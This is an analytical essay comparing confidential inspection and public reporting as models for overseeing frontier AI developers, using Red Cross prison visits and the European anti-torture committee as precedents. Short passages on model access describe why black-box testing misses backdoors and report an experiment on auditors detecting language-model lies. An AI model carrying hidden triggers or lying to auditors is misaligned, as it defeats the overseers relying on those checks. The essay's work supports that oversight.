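# Confidential inspection and public reporting as models for outside oversight of AI developers

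## The two models of oversight and what an AI developer can be asked to show

Outside oversight means that people who neither run an institution nor answer to it examine what goes on inside. Governments, international bodies and charities do this in prisons, factories, nuclear plants and banks. In each case, the institution holds most of the evidence. A prison governor knows which cells visitors never see, and a manufacturer has its own test results. The institution may let an overseer in, or a law may compel it to. Otherwise, the overseer has to work from what is available outside, such as products on sale, public documents, and accounts from former employees and people who say the institution harmed them.

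Companies that develop AI are a recent addition to the list. A small number of firms, known as frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose models. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) described the governance of these models as partly an information problem, because users, campaigners and legislators need reliable facts that the developers hold. As a warning, it cited tobacco companies, which for about fifty years concealed data showing that their products were harmful. A developer may also not know what its model can do, because the range of possible behaviour is vast, and it has some incentive not to look too hard. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), published documents rarely give the precise conditions under which a company tested a model, or reveal whether it softened or withheld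 a bad result.

Overseers work in two main ways. In confidential inspection, the inspector sees places, people or records that the public cannot, and reports first, or only, to the inspected party. The standard example is the International Committee of the Red Cross, whose delegates visit prisoners on these terms. In public reporting, the overseer publishes its findings so that others will put pressure on the party it examined. When the findings accuse someone by name, people usually call this naming and shaming.

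Many real arrangements combine the two models. An inspector may start in confidence but hold escalation power, the authority to go public if the inspected party does not cooperate or improve.

### Four questions that are easy to run together

Confidential oversight does not have to involve deep access, and public oversight does not have to be limited to what outsiders can see, although people often talk as if they did and the pairing is common in practice. Oversight involves at least four separate choices: who grants access, how deep the access goes, who reads the findings, and what happens if the inspected party ignores them.

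Anderljung and colleagues drew a similar distinction when they asked what keeps an outside examiner independent. They concluded that the developer has to give up some control over who does the examining and for what pay, over the scope and methods, over access, and over what happens to the results. Access matters a great deal because whoever grants it has close to a veto over the examination. An inspector who enters by invitation may see everything one year and be refused access the next. A statute removes that dependence, but a right to enter a building is of little use if the important records are on a server the statute doesn't cover.

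An outside reviewer can have deep access to confidential material and still publish its findings. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the developer Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, a private version of its risk report and a good deal of other non-public data. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information before METR published the review. METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing text. The public could therefore read the review, but not everything METR had read. Brundage and colleagues would make a similar split the norm, with boards, executives and sometimes regulators receiving the full audit report and everyone else receiving a summary or a redacted version.

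How much a developer may redact is in dispute. Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that OpenAI denied seeking a veto over entire reports. The company told Reuters that its cuts were normally limited to confidential details, and that evaluators could tell readers if a lot was missing. Anthropic's position was that evaluators it already knows decide what to publish, while it keeps a right to review and approve reports from new ones.

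If an institution shelves a report and the inspector has no power to escalate, the inspector may only be able to ask again. Brundage and colleagues propose a firmer response for AI audits. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, they would have the auditor draw an adverse inference, as financial auditing standards already allow. Publishing a report does not guarantee a response either. Anderljung and colleagues concede that outside scrutiny has an effect only insofar as it changes somebody's decision, and that regulators and the public may need more ways to act than they have.

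### How confidentiality and publicity are supposed to work

Confidentiality gives an institution less reason to refuse an inspector. If the inspector reports only to the institution, it has less need to worry about how journalists, opposing lawyers or competitors might use the findings. An engineer who believes that colleagues rushed a safety test may also tell an inspector who will keep it confidential, but not one who will publish it. The inspector therefore learns more, and can try to persuade managers before they have had to defend themselves in public. The drawback is that outsiders learn little, so they cannot easily tell whether an inspection was thorough or whether anybody acted on it.

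An evaluator's promise not to publish does not remove all of a company's concerns, because the evaluator could still carry proprietary information to a rival. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI worried about this, according to people familiar with the negotiations. The parties discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring an evaluator from working inside two companies at once. But staff will probably say less to evaluators with a colleague in the room. Having employees watch also conflicts with a recommendation by Brundage and colleagues, who want auditors to run tests where the company cannot observe them, so that it cannot tune its models to the test. The concerns about leaks and about tuning are both reasonable, and it is hard to see how one arrangement could fully address both.

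Public reporting works by informing people who can act on the findings, even if the overseer has no power over the institution. Voters and legislators can change the law, courts can use the findings as evidence, customers can buy elsewhere, and investors and insurers can charge more for the risk or decline it. Public reporting can also help the company. Brundage and colleagues expect developers that pass rigorous audits to gain an advantage in selling to governments and regulated industries. They also expect a customer that relied on an independent assessment to be better able to show a court that it took reasonable care.

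Public reports also serve a less obvious audience, rival firms. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that competitors find it socially and legally hard to share detailed safety information in private, so they learn from one another mainly through public documents. Cotra works on METR's investigations and so has a stake in the question, but the argument is about more than pressure on any one company. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from speed than company employees do, could contribute. Readers could also use the evidence to judge whether the evaluator did a competent job.

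The two models reflect a disagreement about what an evaluator is for. Brundage and colleagues compare the work to auditing, where an expert reads confidential material and gives a conclusion that others can rely on. Most readers would then need only the conclusion and some reason to trust the auditor. Cotra thinks it is too early for this approach to the risk of humans losing control of AI, because companies' claims about that risk are too imprecise to verify and there are no settled ways to measure it. If so, a conclusion is worth much less without its evidence, because it rests on judgment calls that other experts might make differently. Cotra accepts that evaluators will still have to leave some things out to protect intellectual property.

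Both mechanisms depend on conditions that may not hold. Private persuasion works only if managers want to improve or fear something worse than the inspector's disapproval. Publicity works only if readers care and have some leverage, and it may also lead an institution to admit fewer visitors and write less down.

### The organisation

A prison inspector can walk through the cells and talk to the prisoners. At an AI company, the material to inspect is the organisation, the internals of its models, and its data about incidents.

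The organisation means the developer's staff, documents and safety procedures. Brundage and colleagues list internal risk assessments, meeting notes, decision logs and records of how the company used its computing power, along with interviews to cover anything undocumented. An evaluator who tested only the model would not find out if managers had pressed a safety team to approve a release early, or if the company was running a more dangerous system internally that it had never offered to customers.

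Commercial secrecy is the most obvious reason for guarding this material. When outside evaluators began to work inside AI companies in 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that the company could not share everything publicly because some information, such as details about computing power and training, was commercially sensitive, and some could help malicious actors. Competition has made companies more secretive in general, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), although some developers publish their models' weights. Legal exposure is another reason, since a plaintiff's lawyer could use a meeting note in which staff discuss a known defect as evidence against the company.

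Removing the secrets and publishing the rest can solve only part of this problem. A person who knew of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that what a company regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. For example, the amount of computing power used in a training run interests competitors and risk assessors for much the same reason.

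### Model internals

An evaluator with black-box access can only send inputs to a model and study its outputs. White-box access also lets the evaluator examine the model's internals, which are its weights, activations and training checkpoints. The weights are the numbers set during training, and they largely determine how the model behaves. Activations are the intermediate values the model computes while processing a particular input, and checkpoints are copies of the model saved during training.

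Chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before its answer or action, is hard to classify by level of access. Charnock and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, allow for it under black-box access, but developers often withhold the raw version. The term "grey-box" is even less precise. Charnock and colleagues use it for limited access to internals, such as some activations or the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, use it for access to logs, prompts and records of the model's actions, but not the weights. A contract that promises grey-box access therefore leaves it largely unclear what the developer must provide unless it lists the items.

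The case for going inside is that questioning a model can cover only a tiny part of the possible inputs. The results depend on how skilfully the evaluator draws out the model's abilities, and Charnock and colleagues note that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. But more access is not better for every purpose. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to play the auditor, and varied how far into a model each could see, how many queries it could make, and how large it was. They gave these auditors three tasks:

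- To estimate how differently a classifier treated two groups, extra queries and a larger auditing network helped more than access to internals.
- To detect a developer that had passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another, access to internals was decisive.
- To detect lies by language models, the first step into the hidden layers mattered most. When the auditor faced kinds of lie it had not trained on, further access did not always help.

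The first two tasks used small classifiers that the researchers built themselves, and the third used four openly available language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters. The numbers do not carry over directly to a frontier model. Still, the experiment is useful to negotiators, because a developer that refuses access to internals might offer more queries or computing power instead, at least for questions that these can answer.

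Developers guard their models' internals mainly to prevent theft. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and the company cannot get it back. Goyal and colleagues point out that even ordinary query access carries some risk, because outsiders can use it to extract training data or to train a cheaper imitation. Each evaluator's computers also become a target. In August 2026, METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen a key for using public models, and that in May others had probed its systems and failed to reach internal data. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information.

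Evaluators can study a model's weights without taking a copy away. Brundage and colleagues suggest monitored devices, work on the company's premises, and secure computing environments that protect both the model and the auditor's tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, have tested one such environment using software from the non-profit OpenMined, but so far only on small systems outside production.

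### Incident data

Incident data are the logs, transcripts and internal records of what happened when an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. They can include the model's instructions, the documents it retrieved, the actions it took through other software, and the version of the model in use.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the value of such records with an invented case. A financial firm's AI assistant, built on another company's model, starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can compare its logs with the assistant's instructions and retrieved documents, but it cannot examine the model. The developer can check whether someone poisoned the training data. A regulator with only the outputs must build a substitute model or probe the assistant's behaviour, and will reach a less certain answer.

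The developer has several reasons for caution here. Transcripts may contain users' private conversations, which privacy law may protect. A full record of an attack could show others how to carry out another. Internal messages may also establish what the company knew and when, which is important if someone sues.

Delay does more damage with incident data than with most documents. Some of the evidence closest to the event, such as the model's activations and the exact text it was given, exists only briefly, and companies rarely save it. A developer may also update a model without announcing it, so an investigator who repeats the original input may get a different result. Dehghantanha and Homayoun found no standard procedure for developers to give such evidence to outsiders. An investigator who spends weeks negotiating for permission may therefore find the ordinary logs but no record of the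 model's state at the moment of failure.

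## Red Cross prison visits: silence in exchange for access

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), founded in Geneva in 1863 to help wounded soldiers, has visited prisoners since the First World War. Its delegates inspect the cells, talk to the inmates and tell the authorities what is wrong, but they tell the public almost nothing. Aeschlimann (2005) reports in *Protection of detainees* that delegates visited 571,503 detainees in 2,435 places of detention in 2004. Aeschlimann headed the ICRC's protection work at the time, and is a good guide to its reasoning, though not a neutral one.

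In a war between states, the Geneva Conventions give the ICRC a right to visit prisoners of war and interned civilians. In a civil war, it has only a right to offer its services. Outside armed conflict, for example when a government locks up its opponents during unrest, it relies on the statutes of the Red Cross movement, which do not oblige a government to accept its visits. According to Aeschlimann, about three quarters of the situations in which the ICRC was visiting detainees were not armed conflicts. Most of its access therefore depended on governments' consent, and the promise of silence was a large part of what it could offer in return.

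### How a visit works

Before the first visit, the authorities have to accept five conditions, which the ICRC describes as non-negotiable:

- Delegates can see all the detainees whom the Geneva Conventions or the access agreement cover.
- They can enter all the premises that detainees use, including punishment cells and the rooms where interrogations take place.
- They can talk in private with detainees whom they have chosen themselves.
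- They can come back as often as necessary.
- The authorities provide a full list of detainees, or let the delegates compile one.

Each condition makes the others harder to evade. With a list of names, delegates can ask after a particular person on the next visit, which makes it harder for a government to make that person disappear. Repeat visits also let delegates check whether guards have punished anyone for talking.

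Under the Geneva Convention of 1929, visitors could interview prisoners without witnesses "as a general rule", which left room for exceptions. In June 1944 an ICRC representative toured Theresienstadt, a camp that the Nazis had turned into a showpiece to hide what they were doing to the Jews. SS officers escorted him throughout, and he could not speak privately with the prisoners. Aeschlimann writes that he left without realising what the place was or what awaited the people in it. The 1949 Conventions made private interviews compulsory, and the ICRC has refused supervised ones ever since. AI companies have discussed a milder form of supervision, in which employees would watch outside evaluators at work.

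A visit starts with a meeting in which the delegates explain their plans and the prison's managers describe how it runs and what has changed since the last visit. Staff then show the delegates around the premises. Private interviews follow, usually taking up most of the visit. Delegates choose where to hold them, such as a cell, the library or the exercise yard, and can talk for as long as is reasonable. A doctor, an engineer or a nutritionist may come along, since many problems involve drains and food. At a closing meeting, the delegates tell the managers what they found, discuss recommendations and note the replies. The ICRC then follows up, often with a written report, and takes matters to more senior officials when necessary.

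Delegates use what a detainee told them only if that person has given express and informed consent. They also treat each account as subjective and check it against other accounts and what they have seen themselves. The consent rule protects detainees, who remain in custody after the delegates leave, but it also means that a report may omit the worst thing a delegate heard because the person who described it was afraid to let it be used. The ICRC therefore warns readers not to conclude that all is well when a report does not mention a problem or even contains favourable comments.

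Few people read the report. A ministry may share it with its own officials and with other parts of the executive that have to carry out the recommendations, but not with parliament or the courts. This keeps the findings out of political fights but also withholds them from the bodies that would normally hold a ministry to account.

Governments get some practical benefits from letting the ICRC into their prisons. It repairs water systems, trains staff, supplies medicine and soap, and carries messages between detainees and their families. This help probably makes governments more willing to accept the visits, so it is hard to tell how much of the ICRC's access is due to confidentiality.

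### When the ICRC may go public

The ICRC regards confidentiality as a working method, not an end in itself, and restated this position in a 2012 policy document on its confidential approach. In a memorandum on its legal privileges, the ICRC (2016) says that confidentiality helps it gain access and hold frank talks, and also protects its delegates, who work unarmed in war zones and depend on the warring parties' trust.

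*Action by the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2005), which replaced guidelines from 1981, also makes the ICRC's silence conditional on a commitment by the authorities to take account of its recommendations. The authorities must keep the reports confidential too. Otherwise a government could publish only the favourable passages to suggest that the ICRC approves of its conduct. If a government tries this, the ICRC reserves the right to publish everything it has.

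When private talks fail, the guidelines allow three stronger measures. The ICRC can quietly approach another government, or anyone else with influence, and share confidential information as far as strictly necessary. It can declare in public that its dialogue with the authorities is going badly, without disclosing what it found or recommended. That is close to the right METR had to tell readers whether Anthropic had removed important text from its review, and part of the purpose is to stop people mistaking silence for approval. Finally, the ICRC can publicly condemn specific violations of international humanitarian law, the law that protects people in war. For that, it requires all four of the following:

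1. The violations are major, and are repeated or likely to recur.
2. Delegates saw them with their own eyes, or reliable and verifiable sources establish that they happened and how extensive they were.
3. Confidential talks, and any approaches to third parties, have failed to end them.
4. Publicity is in the interest of the people affected or threatened.

The fourth condition leaves the most room for judgment. Under the guidelines, the ICRC should weigh people's long-term interests as well as their immediate ones, and it bears a greater responsibility when it witnesses particularly serious events that the public doesn't know about. Aeschlimann thinks detainees generally care more about not being abandoned than about having their situation made public. That is plausible, but the claim comes from the organisation whose policy it supports, and outsiders can't check it because they haven't heard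 the interviews.

The ICRC used this power to escalate against Myanmar's military government. In *Myanmar* (2007), a press release of 29 June, ICRC president Jakob Kellenberger accused the government of forcing thousands of detainees each year to carry supplies for the army. He said that many had suffered exhaustion and malnutrition and that some had been murdered. He also accused the army of killing villagers along the Thai border, destroying their food and driving them from their homes. He said the authorities had consistently refused to discuss these abuses seriously.

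When the ICRC spoke out in 2007, it had already lost most of the access that its silence was meant to protect, because Myanmar's government had prevented proper prison visits since late 2005. Its evidence came mainly from interviews between 2000 and 2005, so the public learned of some of these abuses several years after delegates did. The denunciation did not restore access. In an interview later in 2007, an ICRC official, Edith Baeriswyl, said that the restrictions still made normal visits impossible. Delegates returned to Myanmar's prisons only in 2013, after a change of government. The case shows that the ICRC will speak out once it has lost most of its access. It is weaker evidence about whether a government that still admits delegates has reason to fear a public denunciation.

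### Protection from the courts

A promise of silence is worth less if a judge can order the inspector to testify. The ICRC has unusually strong protection against this. In 1999 prosecutors at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, a United Nations court, wanted to call a former ICRC employee as a witness in the case against Blagoje Simić, a Bosnian Serb official. The judges ruled the evidence inadmissible.

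The judges reasoned that the Geneva Conventions give the ICRC a role and so must give it the means to perform it. In their view, the ICRC could not do so if its staff had to disclose what they learned, so states that had joined the Conventions had also accepted a duty to keep such information out of court. The judges found that the ICRC also had a right to this confidentiality under customary international law, which binds states through their general practice and their belief that the practice is obligatory.

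The privilege is absolute, so a court does not weigh the value of the evidence against the harm of disclosure. One judge, David Hunt, agreed with the result but would have left that weighing open for a future case where the testimony might decide whether the accused was guilty.

The states that negotiated the rules of the International Criminal Court wrote a similar protection into Rule 73. It covers information that the ICRC obtained through its work and the testimony of its present and former staff. It does not cover the ICRC's public statements, and the ICRC can waive it. Prosecutors can use the same facts if they got them from a source independent of the ICRC. If the judges consider ICRC material to be of great importance to a case, they must consult the ICRC, but the ICRC makes the final decision. No other organisation received this privilege. By April 2015, the ICRC had also secured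 legal immunities in 103 countries, usually including immunity from all forms of legal process.

Confidentiality deprives courts of evidence, since a delegate may be the only independent person who saw the inside of a prison. The ICRC does give former detainees certificates confirming that they were in custody, and it issued 39,743 of them in 2004. No comparable treaty protects outside evaluators of AI companies. A plaintiff's lawyer could try to obtain their notes, which gives a company that expects lawsuits a reason to show evaluators less.

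### Abu Ghraib and the CIA's prisoners

Abu Ghraib, a prison near Baghdad that US forces ran after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, is a rare case where outsiders can compare what the ICRC told the authorities with what the authorities did.

In October 2003, ICRC delegates found prisoners at Abu Ghraib naked in bare, dark cells. They broke off the visit and demanded an explanation. The military intelligence officer in charge of interrogation replied that this was part of the process. The ICRC complained in writing the following month, and in late December the army replied, defending the isolation of some prisoners on security grounds. In February 2004, the ICRC gave the occupying authorities a longer report on prisons across Iraq that described brutality during arrests and coercion during interrogations.

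By then the army had opened a criminal inquiry because of photographs that a soldier, Joseph Darby, had given investigators in January. They showed guards abusing and humiliating prisoners. Guards took many of them after the October visit, so the ICRC's protest hadn't stopped the abuse. An army investigation under Major General Antonio Taguba also found that military police had moved a handful of unregistered prisoners around the building to hide them from a Red Cross team, so a list of names and a right to enter every room didn't guarantee that inspectors would see every prisoner.

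The American broadcaster CBS showed the photographs at the end of April 2004, and *The Wall Street Journal* published excerpts from the February report on 7 May. The ICRC then said that the authorities had acted on some of its recommendations but not on others. The leak changed the argument about who was responsible. US officials had blamed a few soldiers, but the ICRC had described a pattern of abuse and had reported it to the people in command before the public knew. The leak probably did not cause the scandal that followed, because the pictures were already on television.

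The ICRC still objected to the leak. Aeschlimann feared governments elsewhere would take confidentiality less seriously or think the organisation had changed its methods. Leaks on this scale had been uncommon. The earlier ones he lists, in Algeria, Greece, Pakistan, Chile and Iran, occurred between 1960 and 1979.

The second American case concerns fourteen men whom the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had held in secret prisons, some for more than four years. The ICRC had repeatedly asked about such prisoners without success. Its delegates first met the fourteen in late 2006, after the government had moved them to the US base at Guantánamo Bay. The men had been kept apart from one another, yet they gave similar accounts of waterboarding, beatings, confinement in boxes and long periods without sleep. In February 2007 the ICRC sent the CIA a confidential report concluding that the treatment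 amounted to torture.

The journalist Mark Danner published the report in 2009. President Barack Obama had already ordered the CIA to close its detention sites and required US agencies to give the ICRC access to detainees in armed conflicts, so the leak could not have caused those decisions. The leak gave the public a careful legal judgment from a body that had interviewed the men. The ICRC's silence had not gained it access to the prisoners while the CIA was mistreating them, so its visits came too late to prevent any of the mistreatment.

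These cases are probably not typical, because people leak reports about scandals and have little reason to leak one about a prison that repaired its water supply after a visit. Successes like that stay confidential, so nobody outside the ICRC can work out how often its method succeeds.

### The appeal that the ICRC did not make in 1942

By the autumn of 1942 the ICRC had received reports that the Nazis were deporting and killing Jews on a vast scale. Its staff drafted a public appeal about the treatment of civilians, in general language that did not name Germany or the Jews. When the committee met in Geneva on 14 October, many members initially favoured issuing it. Philipp Etter, a committee member and president of Switzerland that year, argued against it, and the committee dropped the appeal.

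Members doubted that an appeal would achieve anything. They also feared it would endanger the ICRC's work with prisoners of war, to whom it had access under the 1929 Convention. Switzerland's position as a neutral country surrounded by the Axis powers was also part of the context.

Nobody can know whether the appeal would have saved lives. The Allied governments publicly condemned the extermination of the Jews in December 1942, and it continued. A warning from a neutral body might still have carried more weight with people deciding whether to hide or whether to believe the rumours. The ICRC's silence protected its visits and parcels to captured soldiers, but it did very little for people in the concentration camps, because the ICRC had almost no access to them.

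The current guidelines deal with part of this problem. Under them, the ICRC considers whether publicity would serve the people affected or threatened by the violations, and its responsibility is heavier when the public is unaware of serious events. The guidelines do not cover cases where speaking out for one group would make the ICRC lose access to another.

Critics have called the organisation's silence complicity, in 1942 and since. The ICRC no longer defends its conduct during the Holocaust, and in 2015 its president, Peter Maurer, said it had failed and lost its moral compass. It does defend its present work, arguing that a visit is never an endorsement of the prison and that its aim is to stop abuse while it is happening, which a trial years later cannot do. It leaves prosecution and public campaigning to others and regards its work as complementary to theirs.

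Some former prisoners agree. Patricio Bustos, whom Chile's military dictatorship imprisoned in 1975, says in the ICRC's *What we do for detainees* that the organization registered him and told his family he was alive, which helped guarantee that his captors would not kill him. The ICRC chose this testimony for its own website, but his account is believable because a government has more difficulty denying that it holds someone when an outsider has recorded the prisoner's name. The argument for silence is much less persuasive when delegates cannot visit prisoners.

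### Closed doors in Israel and Russia

Before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Israel routinely gave the ICRC information about Palestinian prisoners and let delegates visit them. After the attack, it stopped both. One of the government's justifications was that Hamas did not allow the ICRC to visit the Israeli hostages in Gaza. In October 2025, according to Business Recorder's *Israel bans ICRC visits to detained Palestinian combatants* (2025), the defence minister, Israel Katz, formally banned visits to several thousand named detainees under a law on "unlawful combatants". Katz said visits would seriously harm the state's security. The ban stayed in place after Hamas returned all the hostages.

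Israel's Supreme Court struck down the ban in June 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli High Court overturns ban on Red Cross visits to security prisoners* reports that the judges cited the lack of a legal basis, decades of precedent and the detainees' rights. On 9 September the ICRC (2026) announced that a team had toured an Israeli military detention facility and met officials there, but had no contact with any detainee. Later that month the court found that the government was violating its ruling and gave it until 11 October to explain how visits would resume (Swan, 2026, *Give Red Cross access to Palestinian prisoners, Israel’s Supreme Court demands*).

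By late October Israel had handed over a list of detainees, including people from Gaza, and the ICRC had started to contact their families. The Yeshiva World's *Israel Provides Palestinian Prisoner Information For First Time Since October 7* (2026) notes that visits had not resumed. Israel had thus met one of the five conditions, the list of names, three years after it closed the prisons to the ICRC.

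Israeli human rights organisations, not the ICRC, brought the court case. Swan notes that the September order followed a petition by four such groups, including HaMoked and Physicians for Human Rights Israel. An inspector that works by quiet persuasion may depend on more outspoken organisations, and on judges, to regain access.

Prisoners of war in Russian custody should be an easier legal case, because the Third Geneva Convention gives the ICRC an explicit right to visit them. In October 2022, after Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had criticised it for inaction, the ICRC said publicly that it had visited hundreds of prisoners of war but needed to see thousands more. Most of the prisoners it has visited since then have been held by Ukraine. Mamedov (2026), a former deputy prosecutor general of Ukraine, asks whether confidential dialogue has become a convenient excuse when Russia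 has blocked access for years, executed prisoners and tortured them systematically. Mamedov points out that the ICRC's 2005 guidelines allow it to do much more.

He is right about the guidelines, which mention inaccessible authorities as one circumstance that can justify public condemnation. But according to Aeschlimann, the ICRC does not comment on detention where it has not visited and has no first-hand knowledge. In Myanmar, it could draw on thousands of interviews from before the government shut it out. A state that keeps delegates away from the start also keeps them from collecting the evidence for a denunciation. The ICRC could still speak out, because the guidelines would let it rely on other verifiable sources, such as the accounts of prisoners who have come home. But doing so would risk the visits that Russia does allow and the ICRC's role in passing news between prisoners and their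 families.

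## The European anti-torture committee: confidential reports with a public statement in reserve

The European Committee for the Prevention of Torture (CPT) has a treaty right to enter places of detention, whereas the Red Cross needs a government's consent for most of its prison visits. The right comes from a convention opened in 1987 by the Council of Europe, a 46-state organisation separate from the European Union. States that join the convention agree in advance to let the committee visit any place where a public authority holds people against their will, and all 46 members have joined. The CPT dates from 1989 and visits police stations, immigration centres, psychiatric hospitals and care homes as well as prisons.

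Once inside a place of detention, the CPT works much like the Red Cross. It talks to detainees in private, reports confidentially to the government and tries to persuade it to change. The convention's drafters thought the methods so similar that they barred the CPT from places the Red Cross already visits regularly under the Geneva Conventions.

### What a state agrees to

The Council of Europe's *European Convention for the Prevention of Torture* (2002) contains the treaty and the drafters' explanatory report. The main articles on access, cooperation and confidentiality are:

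- Article 2 obliges each state to permit visits to any place in its jurisdiction where a public authority deprives people of their liberty.
- Article 3 obliges the CPT and the national authorities to cooperate with each other.
- Article 8 lets the CPT enter any of these places at any time once it has notified the government. Its members can move around freely inside, obtain the information they need and interview detainees in private.
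- Article 9 lets a government object to a particular time or place in exceptional circumstances. The only grounds are national defence, public safety, serious disorder, a person's medical condition and an urgent interrogation about a serious crime. The two sides must then look for another way to proceed, such as moving the detainee to a place the CPT can visit.
- Article 11 makes the CPT's information, reports and talks with the government confidential. It also obliges the CPT to publish a report, with the government's comments, whenever the government asks.
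- Article 13 requires members and experts to keep what they learned confidential even after they leave.

The treaty sets no minimum notice, and the drafters accepted that a delegation might occasionally arrive straight after notifying the government. Routine visits are less of a surprise, because every April the CPT names the eight countries it will visit the following year. It can also make extra visits in response to events. After large protests began in Turkey on 19 March 2025, a delegation went there to see how the police were treating the people they had detained, according to the Council of Europe (2025). It was inspecting police headquarters in Istanbul and Ankara less than four weeks after the protests began, whereas the Red Cross would have had to negotiate access first.

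A government must give the CPT a list of places of detention, but not a list of detainees, which the Red Cross asks for. The Red Cross follows individual prisoners, while the CPT mostly examines how an institution treats the people in it and leaves individual complaints to the courts.

The CPT's recommendations do not bind governments, and it does not rule on whether a state has broken the law. But the treaty allows no reservations, so a state cannot exempt its military prisons, for example, when it joins. A government can lawfully shut the inspectors out only by leaving the treaty, which takes a year.

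### From the visit to the published report

A delegation meets officials when it arrives and again before it leaves. At the second meeting, usually with ministers, it gives its first impressions and lists anything that needs fixing immediately. The full committee later adopts a written report and sends it to the government, which replies. The CPT may follow up with more letters, talks with ministers or another visit. In 2025 it made 22 visits in 20 countries, adopted 25 reports and considered 20 government replies, according to the CPT's *35th General Report* (2026).

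The whole exchange stays secret unless the government asks for publication, and nearly all governments now do. The state-by-state figures in the General Report add up to 546 reports that the CPT had sent by the end of 2025. It had published 500 of them, or about 92 per cent. Half of the 46 unpublished reports were on Russia. Some of the others were recent, such as those on France and Greece that were published in early 2026.

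The treaty does not explain why confidentiality became the exception. One likely reason is that a government can publish its own reply alongside the criticism. The CPT has also told governments that prompt publication makes it easier for donors to pay for improvements. Once most states publish their reports, refusing to do so also starts to look like an admission of wrongdoing.

Some governments have gone further and adopted the CPT's automatic publication procedure. They make a single request to publish all future reports, so they commit themselves before they know what the next one will contain. Eighteen states had done this by the end of 2025, and the United Kingdom and Latvia brought the total to twenty early in 2026. Not all of them have good prisons. Albania is one of the twenty, and in September 2026 the CPT published a critical report on its visit there that January and February.

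Turkey still decides case by case. A Turkish representative told the UN Committee against Torture that her government had allowed publication of 27 of 31 reports and was considering whether to release the rest. In October 2026 the CPT published four more. The Stockholm Center for Freedom's *European anti-torture committee urges Turkey to protect patients, migrant children* (2026) reports that the oldest concerned psychiatric hospitals and care homes that a delegation had visited in April 2018. For more than eight years, Turkish officials could have acted on that report, but campaigners and patients' families could not use it. The overall publication rate therefore makes the system look somewhat more open than it is, because delays and refusals are concentrated in a few countries where outsiders have particular reason to want the findings.

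Governments can withhold a report, but the drafters specified that a state that releases one itself should release all of it. The CPT removes personal data unless the person concerned agrees to publication. Requiring full release is cruder than the redaction terms METR agreed with Anthropic, but it prevents a government from publishing only the praise.

### The power to go public

Article 10(2) gives the CPT one way to speak publicly without the government's permission. It may make a public statement if a state does not cooperate or will not make the improvements it has recommended. It must first let the government give its views, and then two thirds of all its members, not just those present, must vote in favour. With 42 members in office at the end of 2025, that meant 28 votes.

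The first trigger is useful against a government that shuts inspectors out. A state can deny the Red Cross the evidence it needs for a denunciation by refusing it entry, but the CPT can issue a public statement over the refusal itself.

The CPT has discretion over how much to disclose in a statement, but the drafters told it to protect information given in confidence and to be careful about pending investigations. They also expected it to consider any difficulties a government faced in making improvements. A poor state, for example, may be slow to replace a decrepit prison even though it is cooperating with the CPT.

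The CPT has issued twelve public statements, against six states. The first ten appear in the Council of Europe's *Public statements*, and the Council of Europe (2024) announced the two most recent.

| Date | State | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Turkey | Torture in police custody |
| 1996 | Turkey | Continuing torture in police custody |
| 2001 | Russia | Failure to investigate abuse of detainees in Chechnya |
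| 2003 | Russia | Torture and unlawful detention in Chechnya |
| 2007 | Russia | Torture and unlawful detention in Chechnya |
| 2011 | Greece | Migrant detention and prisons |
| 2015 | Bulgaria | Police violence and prison conditions |
| 2017 | Belgium | Conditions during strikes by prison staff |
| 2019 | Russia | Torture in the North Caucasus |
| 2021 | Bulgaria | Psychiatric hospitals and care homes |
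| July 2024 | Azerbaijan | Refusal to cooperate |
| November 2024 | Russia | Refusal to cooperate |

The CPT has issued only twelve public statements, compared with 546 reports, and regards the power to issue them as a last resort. The Council of Europe (2026) had announced no further statement by mid-November 2026.

### What later visits found

In December 1992, after three visits, the CPT announced that torture was widespread in Turkish police custody. Its delegates had found equipment at police headquarters in Ankara and Diyarbakır that matched detainees' accounts of electric shocks and of being hung by the arms. In a second statement four years later, the committee said torture was still common. In 1997, Turkey shortened the time police could hold suspects, and during the 2000s delegates heard fewer allegations of severe abuse. The statements may have helped, but Turkey also became a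 candidate for EU membership in 1999, and the EU was demanding similar reforms.

The improvement either did not last or was incomplete. After visits in 2017 and 2019, the CPT called for "decisive action" against ill-treatment by police and described acute overcrowding in prisons, according to Duvar English's *Int'l anti-torture committee slams prison conditions, police ill-treatment in Turkey*. Two of the reports published in October 2026, one on a 2021 visit, included allegations of beatings and electric shocks and concerns about long solitary confinement, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Council of Europe anti-torture body reports beatings, electric shocks and prolonged isolation* (2026). These allegations do not show that torture is as common as it was in 1992.

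The 2011 statement on Greece criticised the detention of migrants and the state of the prisons, and later visits found much the same problems. After a visit in November 2023, the CPT again called on Greece to reform migrant detention, and to stop "pushbacks", in which officers force people back across a border without legal process. A visit in January 2025 again found structural problems in the prisons, including overcrowding. That June, fourteen years after the statement, Greek ministers showed the CPT a costed five-year plan for prison reform under the prime minister's office.

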